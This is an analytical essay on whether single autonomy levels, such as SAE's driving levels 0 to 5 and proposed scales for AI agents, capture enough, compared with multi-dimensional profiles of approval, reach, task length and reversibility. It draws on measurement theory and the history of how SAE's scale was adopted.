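# The case for simple autonomy levels: what one number gives up and what it gains

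## What an autonomy level records and what it leaves out

An autonomy level is a single number or named step that describes how far a machine acts without a person. The best-known levels are for cars. SAE International, an engineering body, sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0, where a human does all the driving, to 5, where no human needs to drive. Researchers have proposed similar scales for AI agents, which are software that browses, buys and writes email for people. They disagree about whether one number is the right way to describe autonomy. Some would rate several properties of a system separately and not combine the ratings.

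Numbered scales of automation are more than three decades older than the driving levels. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, studied how people on the surface could operate underwater vehicles and mechanical arms with a computer's help, and defined ten levels of dividing decisions between the two. At level 1 the human makes all the decisions and the computer only carries them out. At level 5 the computer chooses an action and carries it out if the human approves. At level 10 the computer decides whether to do the job, does it if so, and decides whether to tell anyone. Later researchers assigned separate levels to gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out, so one machine could rate high on one function and low on another. SAE International first issued its driving levels in January 2014, and the 2026 edition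 of its *Taxonomy and Definitions* keeps the numbers 0 to 5.

### Agents and autonomy

The term "AI agent" has no agreed definition. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) compares the definitions of two leading companies. OpenAI's centres on a system that accomplishes tasks independently for a user, and Anthropic's on a language model that directs its own process and tool use. Lassiter and Bent treat being an agent as a matter of degree along five dimensions. Autonomy is one, and the others are interaction with an environment, learning, goal-directed behaviour and consistency over time.

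A broad definition of an agent is enough for discussing autonomy levels. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines an agent as a software system that contains one or more AI models and takes actions in some environment. The user is whoever makes the initial request, whether a person or another agent. Autonomy is the extent to which developers design the agent to operate without the user's involvement, which can range from direct control to light supervision.

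The word "design" in that definition makes autonomy a choice, separate from skill. A very capable agent has low autonomy if its developer makes it consult the user before each action, while a much weaker one can have high autonomy on a simple, well-bounded task. Feng and colleagues also separate autonomy from what they call "agency", or more plainly "reach", meaning the accounts, data and tools an agent can use. They imagine an agent whose only tool is a calculator, running all day in the background with nobody watching. It has high autonomy but can do almost nothing. An agent with many tools that keeps stopping for feedback has less autonomy but can do far more.

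This definition of autonomy level deliberately leaves out reach, so even an accurate level contains no information about it. A reader who treats the level as a measure of danger or competence will misread it.

Other scales use different boundaries. On a six-step scale that Mirsky proposed in 2025, an agent at L2 carries out well-defined sub-tasks by itself, while an agent at L3 also recognises when a situation exceeds its competence and hands control to a human. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) applies this scale to a group of language-model agents that send email, run commands on a computer and manage files. It places them at L2 because they could not reliably recognise when a situation exceeded their competence. Anyone who reads that rating knows not to count on these agents to stop themselves. But an agent confined to a calendar, with no ability to run commands, could also be rated L2, so the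 rating does not show what an agent can access. A level should also be reported with the name of its scale, because scales have different requirements. A developer can move an agent up or down Feng and colleagues' scale by redesigning what the user has to do, but adding an approval button is not enough to give an agent the ability that Mirsky's L3 requires.

### Numbers that rank and numbers that name

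Autonomy levels look like quantities, so people are tempted to do arithmetic with them. In *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, the psychologist Stevens (1946) gave the standard account of when that is legitimate. He defined measurement as assigning numerals to things according to rules, and he sorted scales by what their rules allow.

On a nominal scale, the numerals only name categories that differ in kind, with no order implied. Stevens's example is the numbering of football players, where any two numbers could be swapped and the scale would serve its purpose just as well. An ordinal scale has an order but no defined distance between its steps. Stevens's example is the hardness of minerals, where we can say that one mineral is harder than another without saying by how much. Any renumbering that preserves the order also preserves the information in an ordinal scale, so the levels 1,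 2, 3, 4 and 5 could become 1, 2, 10, 11 and 50.

Autonomy levels are usually meant to be ordinal. Nobody has shown that the step from 1 to 2 equals the step from 4 to 5, or said what it would mean for them to be equal. Stevens warned that averages taken on an ordinal scale are wrong to the extent that its steps are unequal, though he conceded that researchers who took them anyway often got fruitful results. For example, a firm running one agent at level 1 and another at level 5 has the same average as a firm running two agents at level 3, but only the first firm has an agent working with almost no supervision.

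Legal rules mostly avoid this problem. A threshold is the point on a scale at which a legal duty or permission begins or ends, and it is called a "bright line" when it is easy to apply. Suppose a law requires the operator of any agent at level 4 or above to keep a record of the agent's actions. The rule depends only on the order of the levels, so it would still cover the same agents if the levels and the threshold were renumbered in the same order. If the levels were nominal categories, "or above" would mean nothing, and the legislature would have to list the categories it wanted to cover.

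The alternative to a single level is a profile, which gives each dimension its own rating and doesn't combine the ratings into one number. For example, *The Autonomous Agency Scale* (2026) scores seven dimensions from 0 to 5. It scores each dimension twice, once while the system works on something a user has started and once across idle periods when no user is engaged, so each system gets fourteen ratings. The scale also averages the scores into two composites, one for active periods and one for idle periods. Stevens's warning applies to these averages, but the scale treats the full profile as the meaningful output and never merges the two composites.

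### One agent, described twice

A user who is going to a conference asks an agent to find a hotel, book it, and write to the organisers with an arrival time. The agent can browse the web, send email and buy things through the user's accounts.

Feng and colleagues' scale has five levels, named for the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. This agent might be at level 4, with the user as approver. That description is quick to read, and people can act on it. The user knows to expect requests for a yes or no, but not for help with the plan. An employer can forbid anything above level 3 on company accounts. Someone choosing between this agent and a rival at level 2 can tell that the rival will need more attention. But none of these people can tell from the level whether the agent can open the user's bank account, or how long it will work before anyone looks at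 what it has done.

A profile of the same agent might have four ratings, for approval, reach, task length and reversibility.

Approval concerns which actions require the user's consent. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* describes four settings that form a small ordinal scale. The system can ask before doing anything with a connected app, read without asking, also take low-risk actions without asking, or take all supported actions without asking. A single number for the whole agent simplifies even this one dimension, because the user can choose a different setting for each connected account where the controls are available. The same agent may have to ask before it opens a work mailbox but be free to edit a personal calendar.

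Default settings also complicate the rating. According to Mistral's *Safety and approvals*, its Work agent stops for approval before any action that creates, modifies, sends, posts or deletes something in an outside system. OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* lists human approval as the default for actions that change things, but the person who builds an agent can alter that. Two agents built on the same product can therefore have different levels of autonomy, and a label on the product would describe only its default settings.

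Reach is the set of accounts, files and websites the agent can access. Users control it separately from approval. In ChatGPT, for example, making an app's permissions stricter does not disconnect the app. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* gives advice that is largely about reach. It recommends enabling only the apps the current task needs and warns against requests like "Check my email and handle everything." Such a request is risky even with approvals switched on, because the agent may read a lot of private mail before it reaches an action that needs approval.

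The third rating, task length, is how long the agent works between checks by the user. Booking a room tonight takes minutes. An agent that watches prices for three weeks and books when they fall works unobserved for nearly all of that time, and if it misread the conference dates on the first day, the mistake lasts until somebody checks.

Reversibility is how easily someone can undo what the agent has done. OpenAI lists being hard to undo as one reason an action may need additional review, and its examples include sending an email, deleting a file and making a purchase. Reversibility can vary even within one kind of action. For example, canceling a hotel room is free with some bookings but may cost the full price if the room was prepaid.

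Two invented hotel-booking agents show how much room the single number leaves.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy level (of 5) | 4 | 4 |
| Approval | Asks before it pays | Asks before it pays |
| Reach | One travel site | Travel sites, the whole mailbox, shared work files |
| Task length | Minutes | Three weeks |
| Reversibility | Bookings with free cancellation | Prepaid bookings, sent email |

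B's owner can see from the profile that it would help to disconnect the work files or restrict the agent to refundable rooms, even without changing the approval setting. The owner couldn't learn this from the number 4 alone.

But the profile makes comparison harder. A third agent might never ask for approval, but have access only to a calendar and make only changes that the user can undo with a click. The ratings alone don't determine whether it should be treated more or less strictly than B. Somebody has to choose an aggregation rule, a method for turning several ratings into one decision or number, and that choice involves judging which dimensions matter most.

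Without such a rule, a reader can rank two profiles only when one is at least as high as the other on every dimension. If each of the four dimensions has five steps, with higher steps always meaning less human control or more at stake, there are 5⁴ = 625 possible profiles instead of five levels. If all 625 were equally common, the chance that one agent scored at least as high as another would be 15 in 25, or 0.6, on a given dimension and 0.6⁴, or about 0.13, on all four. Doubling this to cover both directions, then subtracting the few exact ties counted twice, gives about 26 per cent of pairs with a clear order. Real agents probably cluster (long tasks tend to need wide reach), so the true share should be higher. Many pairs would still have no order, whereas on a single scale every pair is either ranked or tied.

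### What the two sides claim

SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) lists several purposes for its levels, including clarifying the human driver's role, answering questions of scope for laws and regulations, and providing a useful shorthand. The general case for a single number is similar. Engineers, users and officials who share one set of levels can discuss a system without describing it from scratch. A legislature can attach a duty to one level, and a company can tell in advance whether that duty applies to its product. A buyer who would never read fourteen ratings can learn from one number what the machine will require of its user.

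The main complaint is that systems with the same number can differ in ways that matter, as agents A and B do. How much this weakens the case for levels depends on what people want the number for. All three arguments work only if systems at the same level are alike in the respect that the engineer, the legislature or the buyer cares about. An employer worried about leaked files cares mostly about reach, and an approval-based level is a poor guide to that. Someone behind a steering wheel needs to know whether they have to watch the road, which is a narrower and more urgent concern.

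## How the SAE driving levels turn five questions into one number

The SAE driving levels describe how a person and a machine divide the work of driving. In the 2021 edition of its standard, J3016, SAE International derives each level from the answers to five yes/no questions about a driving system. One of the answers determines whether the person behind the wheel has to watch the road. The questions rely on three ideas: the driving task, fallback and the operational design domain.

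### What the machine might take over

The levels divide up what SAE International calls the "dynamic driving task", which is what a driver does from moment to moment in traffic. It includes steering, controlling speed, planning manoeuvres, signalling, and noticing, interpreting and responding to other cars, pedestrians, signs and lane markings. Choosing a destination or a departure time isn't part of the task, so navigation software that picks the route has no effect on the level.

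A system counts as doing part of this task only if it keeps doing it from one event on the road to the next. Automatic emergency braking acts only for a moment, so it isn't driving automation in SAE's sense. Ordinary cruise control holds a set speed but doesn't react to the car ahead, so it doesn't count either. A car with both is still at Level 0. Adaptive cruise control, which slows the car to keep a gap behind the one in front, does count.

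Fallback is what a person or the system does when the system fails or reaches the limits of its design. A person can take over the driving or stop the car somewhere safe. A system performs the fallback by bringing the car to a stable stop, which SAE International calls a "minimal risk condition". After a fault, for example, the system might switch on the hazard lights, pull onto the shoulder, park and call for help. Performing the fallback is a separate ability from driving. A system could handle a motorway traffic jam well for an hour and still need a person to take over if a radar sensor failed.

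The operational design domain is the set of conditions in which developers designed the system to work, such as types of road, speeds, weather, time of day and particular places. In one of SAE's examples, a truck drives only by day, carrying parts from a seaport along a fixed route to a distribution centre 30 miles away.

### Five questions, six levels

The questions run as follows:

1. Does the system control either the steering or the speed?
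2. Does it control both at the same time?
3. Does it also detect objects and events on the road and respond to them?
4. Does it also perform the fallback?
5. Can it do all this wherever a skilled human driver could reasonably drive?

SAE International's fifth question asks whether an operational design domain limits the system, so a "yes" means the machine does less. If we instead ask whether the system can drive without that limit, every "yes" across the five questions gives the machine more to do, and the six levels form a single order.

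| Level | SAE's name | Steering or speed | Steering and speed | Detects and responds | Performs fallback | Works everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No driving automation | No | No | No | No | No |
| 1 | Driver assistance | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| 2 | Partial driving automation | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| 3 | Conditional driving automation | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| 4 | High driving automation | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
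| 5 | Full driving automation | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

(For Level 0, SAE's own table has "n/a" in the last column, because there is no system to limit. "No" fits the reversed question, since a system that does nothing does nothing everywhere.)

At Level 1 the system might keep the distance to the car ahead while the driver steers. At Level 2 it also steers, but it can recognise only some of what happens on the road, so the driver has to supervise it and take over at once when necessary.

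Level 3 is the first level at which the person can stop watching the road. A typical example is a system that drives by itself in slow motorway traffic. If it comes to a crash scene it can't handle, it signals the person in the driver's seat to take over and keeps driving for at least several seconds. The person has to be ready to respond to that signal, and also has to react to an obvious failure, such as a burst tyre, even if there is no signal.

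At Level 4 nobody needs to be ready to take over. Suppose a Level 4 motorway system reaches the end of the motorway while the person in the driver's seat is asleep. It may try to wake them, but if they don't respond it brings the car to a safe stop by itself.

Level 5 removes the limits on where and when the system can drive, though a flood or blinding snowstorm that would stop a human driver can also stop a Level 5 system.

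### When one number loses nothing

Five yes/no questions have 2⁵ = 32 possible patterns of answers. Eight of these are contradictory, because a system that controls both steering and speed must control at least one of them. That leaves 24 coherent patterns, of which SAE International names six.

The six levels form a cumulative scale, in which each step includes everything in the steps below. The sociologist Louis Guttman described such scales in 1944. Suppose a teacher asks whether each pupil can add, multiply and do long division. If every pupil who can do long division can also multiply, and every pupil who can multiply can also add, the teacher needs to record only the number of yeses. A score of 2 means the pupil can add and multiply but can't do long division. Three questions give four possible scores and five give six, which is why SAE's five questions fit levels 0 to 5.

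A single number preserves all the answers as long as only the cumulative patterns occur. "Level 3" can then mean only yes, yes, yes, no, no. But the scale's designer can't simply assume that other patterns never occur, because that depends on the pupils or the cars being rated. One pupil who had learned long division without learning to multiply would make the score of 2 ambiguous.

A cumulative scale also avoids profiles that can't be ranked against each other. One pattern of answers clearly outranks another if it has a "yes" wherever the other does, and at least one more. By this test, all 15 pairs of the six named levels have a clear order, but exactly half of the 276 pairs of the 24 coherent patterns do. Steering and speed together have three possible states (neither, one or both), and in 6 of the 9 ordered pairs of states the first is no higher than the second. For each of the other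 three questions, this holds for 3 of the 4 ordered pairs of answers. Multiplying gives 6 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 162, and subtracting the 24 cases in which a pattern is paired with itself leaves 138 pairs with a clear order.

The 18 patterns without a name are therefore the ones to worry about. Seven describe systems that control neither steering nor speed. The nearest real products are warnings, such as blind-spot alerts, which SAE International leaves off the scale because they do none of the driving. Another seven describe systems that control only one of the two. Most of these make little sense, since a machine that can't steer can hardly respond to everything on the road. One exception is adaptive cruise control that works on every road.

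The last four patterns are easier to imagine. A system might steer and control speed on every road while a driver watches. Another might drive by itself on every road but need a person when something breaks. SAE defines Levels 2 and 3 for a limited domain, so strictly neither system has a level. But SAE also treats the entries in its summary table as minimum capabilities, which suggests that the first system would count as Level 2 and the second as Level 3. In that case, readers could no longer infer the answer to the fifth question from the number.

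The other two patterns describe a car that needs a driver to watch the road but can perform the fallback by itself, either in a limited domain or everywhere. A Level 2 car can come close to this by braking to a full stop if the driver stops supervising it. SAE International (2018) called such a stop a "failure mitigation strategy", but the 2021 edition reserves that term for systems that need no supervision. Neither edition counts the stop as fallback, so the car stays at Level 2. The scale remains cumulative here as much because of the definition of fallback as because of the engineering.

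The first two questions also help produce a single number because they ask whether a system does "either" steering or speed control, and then whether it does "both". If SAE International had asked about steering and speed separately, lane centring, which steers to keep the car in the middle of its lane, would get a yes and a no. Adaptive cruise control would get a no and a yes, and neither would outrank the other. The actual wording puts both features at Level 1, but this means nobody can tell from "Level 1" whether the car will steer or brake. Kim, Novakazi and colleagues (2026), in *A Taxonomic Odyssey*, point out that the two features behave very differently from the driver's point of view, and that switching both on together produces Level 2.

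### Two very different Level 4 systems

Even when all five answers are accurate, the level leaves out a great deal. In automated valet parking, which is Level 4, the owner gets out near a car park and the empty car drives in and finds a space. A robotaxi service that covers a whole city, among cyclists, buses and roadworks, is also Level 4. Both systems handle all the driving and the fallback within a limited domain, so they get the same five answers. The fifth answer records that the domain is limited but doesn't specify the limits.

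SAE International acknowledges this. It describes the machine's role and the conditions in which it performs that role as independent, but says that, for simplicity, the standard "collapses these two axes into a single set of levels". For anything from Level 1 to Level 4, an accurate description therefore has to include both the level and the operational design domain, a combination SAE International calls a "usage specification". So the standard that people cite as the model of a single number asks for a number and a description, and the description is easy to leave out because it has no short form.

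Leaving out a system's operating conditions can badly mislead someone who takes the level as a measure of technical achievement. Airport shuttles that run by themselves on enclosed tracks have existed for decades, and SAE International counts them as Level 4. A Level 3 system that drives on open roads in mixed traffic and bad weather is much harder to build. An essay in Technology and Society also criticizes the levels as a guide to innovation, and recommends talking less about the autonomy of self-driving vehicles and more about their "conditionality", meaning the circumstances in which each system works.

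A car's level can also depend on why its use is limited. SAE International allows a car that can drive on all US roads to count as Level 5 even if its maker keeps it out of Canada and Mexico for legal or business reasons. But according to a footnote elsewhere in the standard, business considerations such as potential revenue can also shape an operational design domain. A company might run robotaxis only in one profitable city, using software that could drive anywhere in the country. Its cars would seem to be Level 5 under the first passage but Level 4 under the footnote, which suggests that the city is their operational design domain. An outsider who saw only where the cars drove couldn't tell which level applied.

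### Hard cases

Developers often test driverless cars with an employee in the driver's seat, who watches the road and brakes if the system makes a mistake. The employee is doing a Level 2 driver's job, but SAE International classifies the system as Level 4 if the developer intends the finished product to be Level 4. This saves engineers from relabelling the same software when the employee gets out. However, the number is misleading about what the employee has to do during testing.

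Companies can also move the human out of the car. If a person somewhere else steers and brakes in real time, SAE International calls this remote driving and doesn't treat it as automation. If an empty car drives itself but relies on a remote person to take over when it fails or leaves its domain, it is Level 3. In remote assistance, the person gives information or advice while the car does all the driving. In one of SAE's examples, a Level 4 car stops for an object that looks too large to drive over. A remote assistant sees through the car's cameras that the object is an empty bag and tells the car to go ahead.

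SAE International's *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021) lists a clearer distinction between Levels 3 and 4 among the main changes in the 2021 edition, along with new terms for remote support. Earlier editions allowed only Levels 4 and 5 for vehicles built to run without a driver on board. The 2021 edition also allows Level 3, with a person ready to take over remotely.

The distinction depends on what the remote person does, not how often. Suppose one fleet receives remote advice on every trip, and another needs a remote person to take over after a fault once in ten thousand trips. The first is Level 4 and the second is Level 3, although the first uses far more human labour. Timing also matters. If a Level 4 delivery vehicle develops a fault and parks itself at the roadside, a remote driver can then drive it back to its yard without changing its level, because the vehicle has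 already performed the fallback.

This result is awkward for anyone who reads an autonomy level as a measure of how far a machine acts without people. SAE International avoids the word "autonomous", partly because the word obscures whether a vehicle depends on outside help.

One car can also have features at several levels. SAE International describes a car with Level 1 adaptive cruise control, a Level 2 system for motorways, a Level 3 system for traffic jams and Level 4 valet parking. Its owner might drive to the motorway at Level 0, use Level 2 until the traffic slows, switch to Level 3 in the jam and let the car park itself at Level 4. The level applies to whichever feature is in use. Calling this "a Level 4 car" is therefore risky, because someone could think they can sleep on the motorway when only the parking system is Level 4.

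### Why no test can establish the level

Nobody can tell a system's level just by watching it drive. Section 8.2 of the 2021 text calls levels "assigned, rather than measured" and explains that they reflect the manufacturer's design intent. SAE International considers it impossible to specify a complete set of tests that would identify or verify an automated driving system's level.

Observed performance can't settle the fourth question. A system is Level 4 only if it can perform the fallback whenever it needs to, and even after a thousand successful stops, the next fault might be one it can't handle. Nor does SAE International automatically demote a system designed for Level 5 to Level 4 when it meets a road on which it can't drive. Similarly, a Level 3 user who falls asleep is still responsible for taking over, although they are in no state to do so.

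Assigning a level is still measurement in Stevens's broad sense, but it depends mostly on what the manufacturer knows about the system's design, development and testing, rather than on what an outsider can observe. The level is closer to a manufacturer's statement of what users can expect than to a test score. This causes little difficulty for engineers who share the design documents, but a buyer or an official has to trust the manufacturer or ask to see its evidence.

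The rule also limits what a level can show about safety. SAE International stresses that the standard imposes no requirements and that a level implies no judgement about performance, so a Level 4 system that brakes badly is still Level 4. If a supposedly Level 4 system sometimes relies on a remote person for the fallback, it is correct to call it Level 3, but this does not show that the system is unsafe or breaks the standard.

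### Is the scale ordinal?

Section 8.3 of the same text calls the levels "nominal, rather than ordinal". If that is right, the best-known ordinal scale of automation isn't ordinal, and its numbers only label the levels, as numbers on football shirts label players. The additional notes in SAE International (2016) have no such section, but the 2018 edition does.

SAE explains that the numbers don't rank systems by merit, technical sophistication or the order in which companies will introduce them. This is sensible, and the airport shuttle shows that the levels don't track sophistication. But it doesn't show that the levels are nominal, because an ordinal scale ranks things in only one respect. The harder of Stevens's minerals, for example, isn't necessarily rarer or more useful. The levels could likewise rank cars by something other than quality.

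The levels rank driving systems by how much of the driving the designers give to the machine. At each step from Level 0 to Level 4, the system keeps everything it did on the step below and takes on one more part of the work. The step to Level 5 only removes the limits on where the system can drive. If Levels 2 and 4 swapped numbers, "Levels 3 to 5" would no longer mean the systems that do all the driving, a grouping SAE International uses throughout the standard. The standard also refers to "higher levels of driving automation" and describes the levels as a "step-wise progression", which would make no sense on a nominal scale, where numbers are only labels.

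The order of the levels doesn't carry over to the person's work, because someone can have less driving to do and still have a harder job. A Level 0 driver simply drives. A Level 2 driver steers less but also has to supervise a machine, and a Level 3 user has to be ready to take over without having watched the road. The number of levels is also misleading, because only two of the five steps between them change the person's basic role. While a system is in use, the person in the driver's seat is a driver from Level 0 to Level 2, a standby at Level 3 and a passenger at Levels 4 and 5.

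SAE International also forbids fractions such as 2.5 and labels such as "partial Level 4". This rule is sound whether the levels are nominal or ordinal, because each question allows only a yes or a no, which leaves nothing to put between two levels. For example, a Level 3 system may be able to pull over by itself when there is a clear shoulder but need a person when there isn't. It can't always perform the fallback, so the fourth answer is no and the system is Level 3.

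Some companies ignore the ban. In their review, Kim and colleagues give examples of suppliers advertising "L2+" systems. Some manufacturers use the term when the driver can take their hands off the wheel. The driver still has to supervise, but the plus sign makes the system seem closer to Level 3. Kim and colleagues conclude that the levels are formally nominal, although people widely use them as an ordinal scale. They suggest replacing the numbers with names such as "assisted driving" and "supervised automation", and describing the system's capabilities and domain separately from the human's responsibilities.

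The main evidence behind these proposals is a three-hour workshop with seven experts, which the researchers supplemented with documents such as car manuals and media reports. This evidence shows that people use the levels in different ways, but not how common each use is. People are right to see an order in the levels, but they are mistaken if they assume that a higher level means a better or safer car. Names could lead to the same mistake if one sounded more advanced than another.

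SAE International has kept the numbers so far. Its separate standard for vehicles over 10,000 pounds, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Truck and Bus Automated Vehicle Systems* (2025), also uses levels. SAE wrote the 2021 edition of J3016 jointly with the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), which publishes a technically equivalent text under its own number. In August 2023 the two organizations began a project to replace that text, but in September 2026 the British standards catalogue still listed the 2021 version as current and under review.

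## The argument from a shared vocabulary

SAE International has kept the numbers 0 to 5 through every edition of its standard, despite many complaints about them. The usual defence is that engineers, lawyers, officials and journalists already use these numbers, and would lose more by giving up a common language than they would gain from a better one. This argument assumes that people in different professions have to coordinate their work on automated systems and need common terms to do so, that a short scale is easier to adopt than a detailed description, and that an adopted scale is worth keeping even if it is imperfect.

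Cars are a clear example of the need for common terms. In Gardner Business Media's *Defining What Vehicle Automation Really Means*, Barbara Wendling, an engineer who chaired the SAE committee behind the levels, recalled that when SAE set up its committee on automated driving in 2011, the members saw at once that development would suffer unless technologists, legislators and regulators used the same definitions. The existing terms were ambiguous. To a roboticist, an "autonomous" system is one that works without outside information, but in law it is one that sets its own rules. "Driverless" could describe an empty car or a car with a driver who isn't currently controlling it. A legislature that regulated "driverless cars" could easily cover vehicles it hadn't meant to regulate, or leave out vehicles it had meant to include.

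The third and fourth premises are less obvious.

### When an imperfect convention is worth keeping

The philosopher David Lewis gave the standard account of conventions in *Convention* (1969). One of his examples comes from Oberlin, Ohio, where local telephone calls used to cut out after three minutes. To reconnect, one person had to ring back while the other waited, because both got a busy signal if both rang. Residents settled on a rule that the original caller rang back, though the opposite rule would have worked too. For Lewis, a regular way of behaving is a convention if almost everyone follows it, expects the others to, and prefers to as long as the others do. There must also be an alternative that people would have preferred if the others had followed it, and all of this must be common knowledge.

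Lewis built on the work of the economist Thomas Schelling, who asked in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) how people coordinate when they can't talk first. Schelling asked people where and when they would try to meet someone in New York if they hadn't agreed on a place or time. A majority chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. These choices stood out, and each person could expect the other to notice that, even though other choices may have been more convenient. A government document can make one scale stand out in the same way.

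An example with invented numbers shows why people keep using a convention when a better one exists. Suppose people from different professions meet at random to discuss driving systems. A conversation is worth 2 to each of them if both use the old scale, 3 if both use a better new one, and 0 if they use different scales. If a share *p* of the others use the new scale, a conversation is worth 3*p* on average to someone who switches and 2(1 − *p*) to someone who doesn't. Switching is better only if 3*p* > 2(1 − *p*), which means *p* > 0.4. Anyone who expects fewer than 40 per cent of the others to switch therefore does better by keeping the old scale, even though everyone would gain if they all switched.

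Switching also has costs, such as rewriting manuals and laws. If these are *c* per conversation, *p* has to exceed (2 + *c*)/5, so a cost of 0.5 raises the necessary share to half. The group as a whole should keep the old scale only if *c* exceeds 1, the entire benefit of the better scale.

The fourth premise is therefore safer as advice to one engineer or company than to a whole industry. A company that invents its own scale will confuse the people it deals with. But an agency that every company has to deal with can organise a joint switch to a new scale, because its announcement changes what everyone expects everyone else to do.

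### How the SAE levels displaced their rivals

This happened in the United States in 2016. Two public bodies had described their own levels before SAE International published its standard. An expert group at Germany's Federal Highway Research Institute (BASt) had defined steps from "driver only" to "full automation". In May 2013 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) issued a five-level scale numbered 0 to 4, according to the Center for Automotive Research's *Federal Automated Vehicles Policy Overview and Comments*.

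SAE's first edition followed in January 2014. According to the essay in Technology and Society, the task force largely adopted the German levels, defined them more precisely and added a sixth level at the top. NHTSA's Level 4 had included every vehicle that could perform all the safety-critical tasks without supervision. SAE split that level into its own Levels 4 and 5. For more than two years, a car that could drive itself anywhere would have been Level 4 on NHTSA's scale and Level 5 on SAE's.

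The Crash Avoidance Metrics Partnership, a research body run by carmakers, compared the three scales in its *Automated Vehicle Research for Enhanced Safety Final Report*. It drew up five factors for defining levels and found that SAE's scale fitted them best. This counts in favour of SAE's definitions, although the carmakers chose the factors themselves.

NHTSA's *Autonomous Vehicles Policy Update 2016*, issued that January, still used the agency's own scale. By September NHTSA had replaced it with SAE's. In the *Federal Automated Vehicles Policy* (2016), NHTSA explained that several sets of definitions existed and that standardization had long been needed. It also wanted consistent state laws, so that a manufacturer could develop one fleet instead of 50 versions. NHTSA expected companies to classify their own systems by SAE's definitions, and Mobility Engineering Technology's *U.S. DoT Chooses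 SAE J3016 for Vehicle-Autonomy Policy Guidance* adds that the agency would tell a company if it disagreed with the classification.

SAE and ISO formed a joint working group in 2018 (Open Road Law Blog, *SAE updates J3016 standard for automated driving systems with more clarity*, 2021). It included representatives from nine countries (Butcher, *SAE refines AD and ADAS level definitions*, 2021). The group removed a good deal of North American jargon and published the joint text in 2021.

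China wrote its own standard but stayed close to SAE's. SESEC (2020), a European project that follows Chinese standardization, reported that the draft used J3016 as its reference and also had six levels. The drafters changed how Level 0 deals with functions such as emergency braking and added requirements for monitoring whether the driver can take over. The standard took effect in March 2022. Eleven major carmakers and suppliers drafted it, according to Coco Feng's *China rolls out autonomous driving standards*.

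### How much simplicity explains

All three early scales were short, and SAE's had one more level than either of the others, so simplicity can't explain why it won.

The timing made a shared vocabulary easier to adopt. Brad Templeton, a consultant who worked on Google's self-driving car, recalls in Robohub's *NHTSA/SAE's "levels" of robocars may be contributing to highway deaths* (2018) that people first looked for a taxonomy when Google was effectively the only company developing a fully self-driving car for the roads. There were few products to relabel and few laws to amend, so the cost of switching (*c* in the calculation above) was low.

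Personal connections may have helped too. Bryant Walker Smith, an American law professor, served on the SAE committee that produced the levels. Smith's *Publications* lists a 2012 article on defining automated driving that he wrote with Tom Michael Gasser, the German government lawyer who was lead author of BASt's report. The American and German scales were therefore not independent discoveries of the same six or so natural steps.

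Official support probably mattered most. NHTSA replaced its own scale with SAE's, and SAE offered the 2016 edition free so that legislatures could adopt it. The car industry now cites this support as a credential. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation's *Levels of Automation* introduces the levels as a system that the US Department of Transportation and the United Nations have adopted.

Events in China also suggest that a simple scale isn't enough by itself. Chinese carmakers were already using SAE's definitions before 2022, according to Feng. Yet CnEVPost's *China's definition of driving automation levels comes into effect* (2022) reports that they described their cars in various ways, many of them misleading, and that people expected a national standard to bring order. No Chinese authority had required companies to follow SAE's short scale, though it had been available for years.

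Simplicity helps explain why people adopted levels instead of fuller descriptions. SAE asks for both a level and an operational design domain, but the essay in Technology and Society observes that people now commonly give only the level. Waymo's minivans on public roads in Arizona and slow shuttles on dedicated infrastructure at Heathrow Airport both became "Level 4". This is good evidence for the third premise, though it also shows that the description people found easier to adopt leaves out the conditions a system is designed to operate in.

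The standard behind the six numbers has grown a great deal. The first edition had 12 pages and fully defined only the upper levels, according to Smith in *SAE Levels of Driving Automation*. The September 2026 edition has 52 pages. Engineers can refine the definitions while everyone else goes on saying "Level 3". But none of the early rivals was a profile, so we can't tell from this history whether three or four separate ratings would have spread as well with the same official support.

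### Wendling's defence

In a 2021 interview with Brooke and Visnic, two editors at SAE's magazine division, Wendling made the best-known case for keeping the levels. She called the standard "a convention" that "could be other than it is", but said it was at least comprehensive and internally coherent. When people attack it, she replies that "we couldn't even be having these arguments without this framework and language".

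Her first point fits Lewis's account well. Pointing out that the other person could have rung back instead would be a poor objection to the Oberlin telephone rule. Likewise, critics of the levels need to show not only that SAE could have drawn the lines elsewhere, but also that different lines would be enough of an improvement to justify the trouble of switching.

The reply that critics themselves use SAE's numbers is weaker. Templeton uses the numbers while attacking them because he needs them to say which kinds of vehicle came first, but this shows only that people need some common terms. BASt and NHTSA had already supplied two other sets, and critics could have made much the same argument with either.

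Wendling also describes J3016 as a sort of constitution. It sets out the basic terms, and other SAE committees write more detailed documents consistent with it on subjects such as manoeuvres and system architecture. This partly answers the complaint that six levels leave too much out, because engineers can look up the rest, but it doesn't help people who know only the numbers. Wendling says the standard is "not really aimed at the general public", and that SAE produced a simplified version for laypeople. Yet SAE International's *J3016* (2021) includes among its guiding principles that it should be useful in "engineering, law, media, and public discourse". The case for a shared vocabulary is strongest among people who have read the definitions, but SAE also wants the levels to serve the many people who haven't.

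### "Level 2+" and other unofficial steps

Companies commonly use the label "Level 2+", which suggests that the levels are not a settled convention. Wendling objected to the label, saying "There are no in-betweens!" The driver either has to keep paying attention or doesn't, and if they do, the system is at most Level 2.

People use the term "Level 2+" because Level 2 covers such a wide range. A system that controls a car's speed and keeps it in its motorway lane while the driver holds the wheel is Level 2. So is one that also turns at city junctions while the driver watches with their hands in their lap. SAE's scale doesn't distinguish the two, and the plus sign doesn't do so reliably because no one has agreed on what it adds. Kim and colleagues found that some manufacturers use it for hands-free driving, while Brooke and Visnic describe it more loosely as enhanced ability between Levels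 2 and 3.

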